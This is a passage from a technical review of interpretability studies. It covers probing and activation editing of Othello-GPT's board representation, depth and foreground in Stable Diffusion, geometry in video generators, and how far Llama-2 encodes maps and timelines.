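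These results are much stronger evidence than the probe scores alone, because they show that the network uses the board. The unreachable boards also show that the network had not just stored the legal moves for each complete position, since these positions could never have appeared in training.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the linear probes had failed because the discs were labeled black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The three researchers therefore relabeled each disc as "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent). The best linear accuracy rose from 75.0 percent to 99.6, slightly above the 98.7 percent that a non-linear probe reached with the black and white labels.

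A linear probe can use only one of the two labelings, even though they contain the same information once the probe also has access to whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| m | t | Color of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (Black to move) | black |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (White to move) | white |
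| −1 (yours) | 1 (Black to move) | white |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White to move) | black |

The color is black when the product of m and t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only calculate am + bt + k, with fixed numbers a, b and k, and answer "black" when the result is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0. To get both white rows right, it needs a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which together give k < 0. No value of k satisfies both conditions.

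This also helps explain the scores. Over a game of 60 moves, about 47 percent of the squares are empty on average. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 74 percent of the time (47 plus half of 53). The linear probes for black and white did little better, at 75.0 percent here and 79.6 percent in the earlier study. Empty squares are easy to find because each token names a square, and a square stays occupied once someone has played on it.

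The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the older method's 0.12. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results make it less likely that the probe fit the new labels by luck. That could happen if a researcher tried enough labelings, but a lucky fit would be unlikely to control the network's predictions this well.

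So a linear probe may fail because the researcher chose different coordinates from the network's, even if the network represents the relevant information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Suppose a network calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would fit it imperfectly, but a probe for squared distance would fit it exactly. Image generators raise the same problem. An object's size in a photograph varies with 1/Z, where Z is its distance from the camera, so a network might represent 1/Z. A linear probe trained to predict Z could then miss much of what the network represents.

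Researchers are still revising their account of how Othello-GPT represents the board. The usual probes learn a separate direction for every combination of square and label, treating "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that squares and colors are distinct concepts and use probes that treat them that way.

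An edit can also mislead researchers if the network keeps a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for one. They trained a linear probe at the sixth layer that was 99.4 percent accurate. They then removed the directions it used from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. The new probe was 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among three labels. This makes a second linear copy at that layer unlikely, though a non-linear copy could have survived.

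### Boards that come too late or go unused

If Othello-GPT always computed the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked this by applying the network's final output step to every layer and finding where the full set of legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, increasingly so toward the end of the game. The pattern persisted when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the discs that make each legal move possible.

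One explanation is that the late game allows shortcuts. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares become more likely to be legal, so a network can often predict legal moves with a rule such as "play on an empty square that has discs around it". But edits to the network's internal board still worked after move 30, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have at least two ways to reach its late-game predictions, one of which uses the board.

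The network is also least reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises through the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with the very low error rate reported earlier, which counts only the most probable move. The board probes also lose accuracy late in the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could not tell whether the network represents the board less accurately because it has shortcuts, or developed the shortcuts because it has trouble representing the board.

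Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a sharper mismatch between what a probe can read and what the network uses. They trained their own eight-layer network and edited one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predictions as intended, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, even though probes there identified 99.5 percent of the squares correctly. By then the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves, and the information remains in the activations. The successful edits in the other two studies covered several layers at once, so they do not conflict with this finding.

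Hazineh and colleagues found that a single-layer network made legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe decoded most of its board, but editing that board did not change the network's predictions in the intended way. A network with four layers and one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier positions) behaved much like the full-sized one. The researchers averaged these comparisons over only 50 games, but the contrast suggests that most of a board can be decoded from a network even when the network does not use that board to predict moves.

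### Many local rules

These experiments don't show how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg note that it can't replay the game and update the board after each move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to do successive steps.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They traced one rule to a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number. When the last move was A4 and there are discs on both B4 and C4, the neuron shifts the model's representation of the board toward one where the opponent owns B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because A4 may have enclosed the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is sometimes wrong, because A4 may have been legal due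 to a different line, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

The researchers found similar specialization in how the network computes legal moves from the board. An Othello move is legal when, in at least one direction from the empty square, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs ends in one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns. For about three-quarters of them, they found a neuron in the middle or later layers that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns allowing the same move, almost without error.

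The post was an interim report, and its claim that such rules make up the whole algorithm was a best guess. It could not rule out that the network also uses one compact procedure. A working note behind it, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule, and its claim that there are many others is also a hypothesis.

Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the sixth layer, the trees explained 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Replacing the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees left the network's predictions mostly intact, while removing them sharply reduced its performance.

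They also tested whether individual rules did what the trees implied. If H3 is legal because of a diagonal, switching off the neurons assigned to that diagonal should make H3 less probable. It should have less effect in positions where H3 is legal because of a row. On the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the targeted cases and 8 percent of the others. The rules therefore do affect the network's predictions, but in most targeted cases the move kept a substantial part of its original probability through some other mechanism. Singh and colleagues also report a 2025 finding by Jim Maar that some circuits carry changes of ownership across many moves, which does not fit an account based purely on local rules.

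### Do local rules count against a world model?

The argument for yes is that Othello has a single flipping rule, and someone who has understood it can use it anywhere on the board, or on a larger board. The network seems to have learned separate approximations for different parts of the board, along with other rules that correct the mistakes these make. This is closer to how patch-based image generators work, assembling a picture from fragments that fit locally. It would also explain why Othello-GPT occasionally makes errors that a very short program would never make.

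This objection still holds despite the network's success on unreachable boards, because a board that is new as a whole can still consist of familiar lines of discs. A network with a detector for each of the 1,036 patterns would find the legal moves on any board, including an unreachable one. The experiment rules out memorized positions as the explanation, but it cannot distinguish a general understanding of the rules from a complete set of local detectors.

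The argument against treating Othello-GPT as a patch generator is that its local rules share a representation of the board. Early rules update the state of particular squares, and later ones use that state to determine which moves are legal. A patch generator has no such shared record of the scene. If Othello-GPT went straight from fragments of the move list to predictions, changing one disc in the representation would not correctly change the moves it predicts. Singh and colleagues therefore treat their rules as operating on a world model, not as an alternative to one.

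The network's architecture is also a reason to judge its collection of rules less harshly. When Othello-GPT processes a move, it cannot start from the finished board of the previous move. It completes that board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next position cannot use it, so they have to work from partial information. A reply to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that combining many heuristics may be close to the best method available to such a network. On that view, the local rules result from the limits of the architecture and do not show that the network failed to find the structure of the game.

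The second answer is more convincing if "world model" means a representation of the current state, because that definition doesn't require the network to compute the state elegantly. The first answer works better against stronger claims. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with a hidden model of both the board and the rules, which cover how the board updates and which moves are legal. The evidence is good for the board but weaker for the rules, because a network can track the board accurately without representing the general rule for how it changes.

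### More models and more games

The early experiments all used small networks trained from scratch on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard tried seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Two moves with a 0.1 percent chance of error each would give a rate of only about 0.2 percent, so the models' accuracy on single moves did not carry over to even a two-move continuation.

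Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as the most solid evidence yet for an Othello world model, but their method supports a narrower conclusion. They looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's and found similarities of 69 to 97 percent, but they did not edit any activations. Two models could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the board, such as both representing how far the game has progressed. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and what they shared was not yet an accurate representation of the position. They still chose illegal moves 15 to 18 percent of the time when trained on championship games, and 27 to 38 percent when trained on random games.

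In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) better test what the board representation consists of. They trained each network on a mixture of games that share a board but have different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. Enclosing one or two discs has the same result as in ordinary Othello, but when a move encloses three, the middle disc keeps its color, so the same list of moves leads to different boards in the two games. In a variant less like Othello, enclosed discs disappear and a player can move next to any disc of their own color.

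The networks represented a disc on a given square in largely the same way, whichever game's rules had put it there. Chawla and colleagues used the probe directions for ordinary Othello to edit the board representation in either variant, and this changed the predictions almost as well as using directions learned from the variant itself. That is hard to explain if each local rule has its own separate record of the discs it depends on, though it doesn't show that the networks use general rules to update the board.

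In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary so that each token referred to a different square in a second version of the same game. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of the activation space at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for directions shuffled at random and rotated the same way. When they applied the rotation to activations from a game in one vocabulary, at any layer but the last, the network went on to predict the corresponding moves in the other vocabulary almost perfectly. The two boards had the same internal structure despite their different tokens.

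The network still has to predict different moves when the rules disagree. For ordinary Othello and the variant that spares middle discs, the researchers traced this choice to a small circuit in the middle layers. The circuit is active mainly for squares whose contents differ between the two games. In positions that could belong to either game, the researchers looked at moves legal in only one game. Those legal in ordinary Othello normally received 48 percent of the probability given to such moves. Steering the circuit in one direction raised that share to 68 percent, and steering it in the other reduced it to 1 percent.

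Whether the network tracks both possible boards seems to depend on how often it has to. Games that fit both ordinary Othello and the variant with disappearing discs become extremely rare after about 12 moves. In those rare positions, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99 percent accurate at the fifth layer, while a probe for the variant's board was only 67 percent accurate. The network mostly represented the ordinary board, although the moves still fit both.

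### From Othello to ordinary language

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict symbols cannot come to represent the state behind them. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that this state changes with every move, so the network has to do more than store fixed facts. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar evidence from chess, where researchers decoded pieces from a network's activations and changed its move probabilities by editing those activations. These studies do not show how often prediction produces such representations in models trained on ordinary text.

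Othello is an unusually favorable case for learning a world model. The full list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas a news story or a novel leaves most of its world undescribed. The board has only 64 squares, each with three possible states, and the network trained on 20 million error-free games. Most importantly, a network can hardly predict legal moves well without taking account of the board. In ordinary text, grammar and familiar phrases are often enough to predict the next word, so training rewards representing the situation much less consistently.

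General language training did not help much with Othello either. Yuan and Søgaard compared models pretrained on ordinary text with models that started from random weights. When training games were scarce, the pretrained models usually did worse. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 chose an illegal move 74 percent of the time if it had been pretrained and 49 percent if it had not. With the full set of games, the difference disappeared. The models learned to track the board from the Othello data, so finding that ability in them is little evidence of what they had represented before.

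The network trained on championship games is a closer analogy to a model of human text, because people with their own aims produced its data. Its top choice was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and non-linear probes misread at least 9.4 percent of its board. Later tests of move sequences, summarized by Cao and colleagues, found that it could predict different moves from the same position depending on the moves that had led to it. This network saw less than 1 percent as many games as the one trained on random play, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of human strategy from the effect of having less data.

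## Stable Diffusion: depth and foreground inside an image generator

Chen and colleagues applied the method of the Othello study, probing and then editing, to the first version of Stable Diffusion, from 2022. Image generators have changed a great deal since then, so the results describe only one early model. Later studies of newer generators have kept parts of the design, including one of its main weaknesses, the use of estimated depth labels.

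### The pictures and their labels

Researchers can replay an Othello game to get an exact record of the board, but they can't measure the hotel room in a generated picture because it doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues therefore used two other networks to label the pictures. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel in a single image, and TRACER marks the pixels that belong to the most eye-catching objects, which count as the foreground.

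They generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different caption and different starting noise. They discarded those that had sexual or violent content, were visibly corrupted (about a tenth of the total), lacked depth (such as black-and-white comic art), or had no foreground object that TRACER could find. This left 617 pictures, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

MiDaS outputs values proportional to 1/D, where D is the distance from the viewpoint, rather than distances in meters. These values suit a linear probe if the network also represents inverse distance.

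The denoising network has 16 self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues trained a separate depth probe and foreground probe for each layer at each of the 15 denoising steps, making 240 of each. In some layers, the activations form a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. The depth probe computes one weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers at each position, and the program enlarges the resulting map to the picture's full 512 by 512 pixels. The weights are the same at every position, so the probe itself cannot store where objects usually appear, although the activations may contain information about position.

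The foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If TRACER marks 100 pixels, the probe marks 80, and 72 are in both masks, the score is 2 × 72/(100 + 80) = 0.8. The score ranges from 0 for masks with no overlap to 1 for identical masks. The depth score is the root-mean-square error. It has no physical unit here, so a value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

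### What the probes found

Chen and colleagues compared the trained network with an untrained copy and with a layer of Stable Diffusion's image compressor, which converts pictures to and from the smaller grid. They gave the compressor the partly denoised grid from the same step.

| Source of the activations | Foreground overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
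| Image compressor, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image compressor, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The figures for the untrained network come from its best layer, while those for the trained network are averages, so the comparison slightly favors the untrained one. Even so, 0.30 is a weak baseline for foreground. If the foreground covers a quarter of a picture, a program that marks every pixel as foreground scores 2 × 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

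The compressor is a stronger baseline, at least at the last step, when its input is no longer noisy. It was trained only to compress and restore pictures, yet a linear probe can recover much of the foreground from it, with a score of 0.71. The depth error is still high, at 0.84 compared with 0.47 for the denoising network. The evidence that the denoising network does something distinctive is therefore stronger for depth than for foreground.

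The finished picture also contains the depth information, since MiDaS computed the labels from it. But the denoising network makes depth available to a simple weighted sum, and the compressor mostly does not.

Probes on the network's convolutional layers generally did worse, improving only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 positions, so that a three-by-three window covered a large part of the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that computing depth requires information from the whole picture. This is consistent with the patch theories fitting networks with attention less well.

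### Moving an object by editing activations

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the foreground object without changing the caption or the starting noise. The procedure had five steps:

1. They took the TRACER mask of a test picture and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically.
2. They started generating the picture again and paused at a self-attention layer.
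3. They adjusted the layer's activations in small steps, following the probe's gradients, so that the probe's prediction changed to match the shifted mask. The probe's weights stayed fixed.
4. They put the adjusted activations back and let the network continue. They repeated the edit at the self-attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five denoising steps.
5. They ran TRACER on the new picture and compared its mask with the shifted one.

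For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and filled the gap at the border with the map's edge values. They edited every self-attention layer during the first three denoising steps. They tested five random shifts on each of the 371 test pictures, for a total of 1,855 trials per experiment.

The median overlap between the new foreground and the shifted mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures, where a large object still overlaps with its own shifted outline. The edits reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. In both experiments, they closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the unedited result and a perfect match, whereas the Othello edits removed nearly all the errors.

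This is good evidence that the network uses what the probes detect, because only the activations changed. However, the baseline was an unedited picture rather than one made with an equally large edit to the activations in an unrelated direction. That control would have been useful, but a random edit is unlikely to move an object to a place the experimenters chose in advance.

Edits late in the generation process could not effectively move the foreground object, which suggests that the network sets the position of objects early and adds detail in the remaining steps.

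### Depth labels without a known scene

A probe trained on MiDaS's labels learns to predict MiDaS's output, including its mistakes. If MiDaS tended to rate the lower part of any picture as near, a probe that detected low position in the picture would appear to detect depth. The edits don't remove this problem, because MiDaS and TRACER also scored the edited pictures.

Chen and colleagues sensibly removed corrupted pictures, because MiDaS and TRACER work poorly on them. The scores therefore cover only pictures that already looked coherent, and the removed pictures may be the ones in which the generator failed to keep track of the scene.

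One solution is to give the generator pictures of a scene whose geometry is known. Ding (2026) did this in *Beyond the Training Cameras* with eight networks, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a later release in the same series. Each of the 48 computer-generated scenes contained a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As a virtual camera moved around the spheres, the program adjusted its zoom and angle to keep their centers at the same two pixels. A linear probe therefore could not use the spheres' positions in the picture to predict the direction from which the camera viewed them.

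Ding also trained a small network to predict the direction from measurements of the picture, such as the size of each sphere and the position of its shadow. The table gives the average error in degrees, which would be 90 for random guessing.

| Predictor | Camera positions similar to those in training | Camera positions far from those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
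| Small network using picture measurements | 2.4 | 63.4 |

When the training and test pictures came from the same range of camera positions, a few measurements of the picture did as well as Stable Diffusion's activations. The probe on Stable Diffusion did much better only at positions outside that range, so an ordinary test, which stays within it, would not have shown the difference. A probe on the model's input had an error of 28.6 degrees even within the range, so the network's layers had put the information into a more usable form.

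This answers the worry about labels for one property of simple scenes, but it does not establish that the network represents an abstract angle. Ding points out that visual cues could produce the same result if they change with the viewing direction in the same way in every scene. The results also varied between models, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 had an error of 22.3 degrees at unfamiliar positions. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, no network represented direction in a single way that held across all the scenes.

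### Does depth appear before the picture does?

In their 2023 study, Chen and colleagues could decode the outline of the foreground object at the second of 15 steps, when the image still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, the depth probe recovered the layout by step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the noisy images until step 11. This timing might suggest that the network determines the scene before the picture.

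However, the noisy image is the network's input at each step, not its best guess about the result. That guess can be calculated from the network's estimate of the noise. Let the noisy value of a pixel be x = a·c + b·n, where c is the clean value, n is the noise, and a and b are known for each step. If the network estimates the noise as n̂, its estimate of the clean value is (x − b·n̂)/a. For example, with a = 0.6, b = 0.8, c = 5 and n = −1, the noisy value is 2.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.75, its estimate of the clean value is (2.2 + 0.6)/0.6, or about 4.7, which is much closer to the true value of 5 than the noisy value is.

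The clean estimate is therefore the fairer comparison. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, decoded these estimates at every step in newer models and measured how well they matched the caption. The match rose steeply and then leveled off, at about 11 percent of the way through denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent for FLUX.2-dev. At that stage the estimates already showed the main layout. In a 15-step process, this would be around step 2 or 3, close to where Chen and colleagues first decoded the foreground, though the comparison is only approximate because the models and their noise schedules differ.

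Activations can contain some of the layout even earlier. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes predicting a rough version of the final layout from the middle of the network during the first step, before the network had finished its first estimate. The predicted and actual regions shared about 26 percent of their combined area, which for a single pair of masks is a Dice score of about 0.41. The layout was mostly settled halfway through denoising. The early prediction shows that layout information appears early inside the network, but not that this information is missing from the estimate produced at the end of that step.

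*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) tested that possibility directly in generators of human movement instead of pictures. The models turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a few seconds of joint positions. Ghorbani could calculate balance, flight and falling from those positions, so the labels did not depend on another network's predictions. Ghorbani was responding to reports that video generators represent physical plausibility better than their outputs show, and expected to find something similar.

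A first comparison seemed to confirm this. Linear probes applied a fifth of the way through denoising predicted how balanced the body would be in the final movement. The table gives R², the share of variation each predictor accounted for, in one of the models.

| Source of the prediction | R² for balance |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the noisy input | 0.38 |
| Linear probe on the clean estimate | 0.72 |
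| Balance calculated from the clean estimate | 0.78 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.84 |

The layer's lead disappeared when Ghorbani tuned the predictors equally carefully and allowed them to be non-linear. The clean estimate then reached 0.89 and the layer 0.86. A predictor given both sources did no better than one given the estimate alone. The test could detect a real advantage, since it found a signal that Ghorbani had planted in the layer to raise R² by only 0.005.

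The one exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, for which adding a layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 at the same stage of denoising. The advantage faded as the estimate improved, and after 60 percent of the steps no layer added more than 0.02.

Ghorbani explains the general pattern by noting that the network computes its clean estimate from the activations and the noisy input, so the estimate cannot contain information about the outcome that is in neither of them. But a probe may do better on the activations only because the information is easier to extract from them. Chen and colleagues compared activations with noisy images, and in the movement models the noisy input was by far the weakest baseline.

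Depth in Stable Diffusion may not behave like balance; it could be an exception, like the falling rate. Someone could check by training equally flexible probes on Stable Diffusion's clean estimates and its activations. Until someone does this, the early probe scores are good evidence that the network fixes the layout early, but they are poor evidence that it represents a scene before it represents a picture.

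Ghorbani also compared movements generated from the same sentence, so that a predictor could not succeed just by recognizing the sentence. Chen and colleagues used a different caption for every picture. A caption for a portrait already implies a large foreground figure near the center, so their probes may partly reflect the caption. The editing experiments avoid this problem because the caption stayed the same.

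### Layout or three-dimensional geometry?

A foreground mask records which pixels belong to an object, information that someone would need even to make a flat collage from paper cutouts. Moving the mask also moves the object, which shows that the network uses a variable for the main object's position, but not that this variable has anything to do with distance.

The depth edits are somewhat better evidence, because a depth map has many values and the whole arrangement moved. But shifting a map sideways or upward leaves its values unchanged, so the edits weren't meant to bring anything in the picture nearer or move it farther away. A network that represented which regions go where in the picture, but not three-dimensional space, could respond in the same way.

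A more direct test would change only an object's distance. If a car on a flat road moves from 10 meters away to 20, its image should shrink to half its height, its tires should touch the road higher in the picture, and anything standing between the two positions should now cover part of it. An experimenter could edit the car's depth and check whether the network makes these other changes without further instruction.

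Chen and colleagues came close to this in an appendix. They copied an object's depth values to another part of the map and then increased the copy's depth. A second object appeared in the generated picture and looked farther away as its depth increased. In one example it also became smaller, but they had already shrunk the copy's outline in the edited map to respect perspective, so the network may only have filled the smaller outline. In two other examples, the added objects became blurred, as distant objects often are in photographs. The blur is more interesting because the map specified only depth, not sharpness. These were a few hand-made examples without scores, so they are suggestive at most.

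Ding tried to change the viewing direction of scenes in PixArt-α, a more recent image generator, and mostly failed. The viewing direction occupied a plane within the activations, so two numbers were enough to describe it. Later layers depended on this plane. When Ding removed the variation within it, the error of a probe on the next layer rose from about 7 degrees to 37, while removing other directions had little effect. Yet when Ding set the plane to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees in the eight scenes that the generator could reproduce faithfully, the view moved by 7 degrees at most. The edits instead changed the shadows, the material of the spheres and the texture of the ground.

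The edit may have failed because it covered too little of the picture. Ding changed activations only where the spheres were, about 5 percent of the picture, and the floor and background also determine the perspective. Chen and colleagues edited the entire grid. Still, the result shows that a network can pass geometric information from layer to layer without that information controlling the geometry of the picture. The 2023 experiments showed that editing activations can change a picture's layout, but whether it can also change distances remains largely untested.

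### Newer visual generators

Recent work has turned to video generators, whose training rewards geometry more directly. When a camera moves through a room, near objects shift across the picture faster than distant ones, so a network must reproduce that difference to predict the frames well.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, added noise to real videos, ran one denoising step and recorded the generators' activations. From four frames, a probe predicted each pixel's depth, the camera's position, and the location of every visible point in a single three-dimensional space. The table gives the average error for the points, multiplied by 10 as in the study.

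| Network | Videos of single objects | Videos of larger scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, which processes each frame separately | 0.56 | 2.81 |
| Fast3R, trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| WAN2.1-14B, a video generator | 0.28 | 1.05 |

The video generator came close to the specialized network, Fast3R, on single objects and did better on larger scenes. Fast3R had an advantage on the single objects because it had trained on the dataset they came from. Size alone did not explain the generators' scores. The error was 23 percent lower for the large version of WAN2.1 than for the small one, but 2 percent higher for the large version of CogVideoX, another generator. Huang and colleagues suspect that additional training data helped the larger WAN2.1.

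Their probe was a small transformer with four blocks, much more powerful than a weighted sum. It could combine information from different frames, so it could have done some of the reconstruction itself. But the same probe did far worse with DINOv2's activations, so a good description of the separate frames was not enough by itself for the probe to reconstruct the scene equally well.

The labels are still estimates, which Huang and colleagues produced with VGGT, a network trained to reconstruct scenes. Their probe is a smaller version of VGGT's design. The estimates are probably better than those for Stable Diffusion, because the videos show real places and VGGT could use every frame. But the scores measure agreement with VGGT and do not show whether the generators use the geometry to make videos.

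The study also found the most geometric information in the middle layers and at fairly low noise levels. In the 2023 study, layout appeared in Stable Diffusion's early steps, when noise is still heavy. These findings are compatible, because the networks may fix a rough layout under heavy noise and represent precise geometry once more of the picture is visible.

In *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe to compare video generators with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text. The figures are averages over eight generators and ten vision-language models.

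| Task | Video generators | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Locating points in space (error, lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.223 |
| Recovering camera motion (score up to 1) | 0.527 | 0.330 |
| Naming the kinds of object present (score up to 100) | 69.9 | 92.1 |
| Grouping the pixels of each object across views (overlap, percent) | 13.2 | 22.7 |

The generators did better than the vision-language models on geometry but worse on objects. Grouping pixels resembles Chen and colleagues' foreground task, since both require a probe to find object boundaries. A network can therefore separate objects well without being good at geometry, which is another reason not to treat control over a foreground mask as evidence of three-dimensional structure.

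Four representative models kept the same order when Shen and colleagues varied the probe from one layer to six, so the ranking does not depend on a particular probe. The geometry labels again came from VGGT. The generators received 76 frames of each video and the vision-language models received 20, which may explain part of the generators' lead in geometry. The two groups also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning to generate video. It also cannot show how much geometry a network could learn from text alone, because the vision-language models had learned from pictures too.

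## Llama-2: maps and timelines read from names

Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, learned from text alone. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a linear probe could still recover a map of the world from the models' activations. They regard such a map as a basic ingredient of a world model but do not claim it is a simulator. The location of Paris stays the same, while an Othello board changes with every move, so they were looking for stored facts rather than a state the network has to keep updating.

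### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled nearly 187,000 names in six lists. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token. In every layer, this gave a table A with one row per name. A second table, Y, held the latitudes and longitudes, or the dates. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

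The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual names. The solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ using only the training names and scored the probe on names it had not seen.

The table gives R² for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. The non-linear probe had one hidden layer of 256 units.

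| List | Names | Property predicted | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
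| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probe did hardly better than the linear one, so a weighted sum captured most of what either probe could find. Both did worst on the New York list, probably because it consists largely of obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. Larger models did better on every list, and accuracy rose through the first half of the layers before leveling off. Pythia, an older family of models trained on about a seventh as much text, did clearly worse.

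The probe did about as well on a name alone, such as "Fenway Park", as on a question asking where the place is. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

### How a probe can supply the geography

These scores do not show that Llama-2 stores a map. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could supply the coordinates.

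Take three invented countries, Aldia, Bremia and Cadria, centered at latitudes 10, 30 and 50. In each country, half the cities are 2 degrees north of the center and half are 2 degrees south. Suppose a model represents every Aldian city as (1, 0, 0), every Bremian city as (0, 1, 0) and every Cadrian city as (0, 0, 1). For activations like these, the ridge formula makes each country's weight equal to

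(sum of its training cities' latitudes) / (number of those cities + λ).

With a small λ, the three weights are close to 10, 30 and 50, so the probe puts every city at the center of its country. Each prediction is off by 2 degrees, so the mean squared error is 4. The variance of all the latitudes is about 270.7, so R² is 1 − 4/270.7, or 0.985. That is higher than the real probe's score, although nothing in this model's activations places Aldia closer to Bremia than to Cadria. A probe trained on false labels that swapped Bremia and Cadria would fit the false map equally well.

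*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did a similar calculation with most of the real places. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country's average gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so country membership alone could produce a better score than any of the Llama-2 probes achieved. For historical figures, the century of death alone gave an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the list covers nearly 2,800 years.

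### Leaving out countries and continents

One way to test the counterexample is to leave all of one country's cities out of the probe's training data. If Cadria has no training cities, the formula gives it a weight of 0/(0 + λ), which is zero, so the probe predicts the same default latitude for every Cadrian city, wherever Cadria is. If the model instead represented Cadrian cities as lying north of Bremian ones, the probe might place them correctly.

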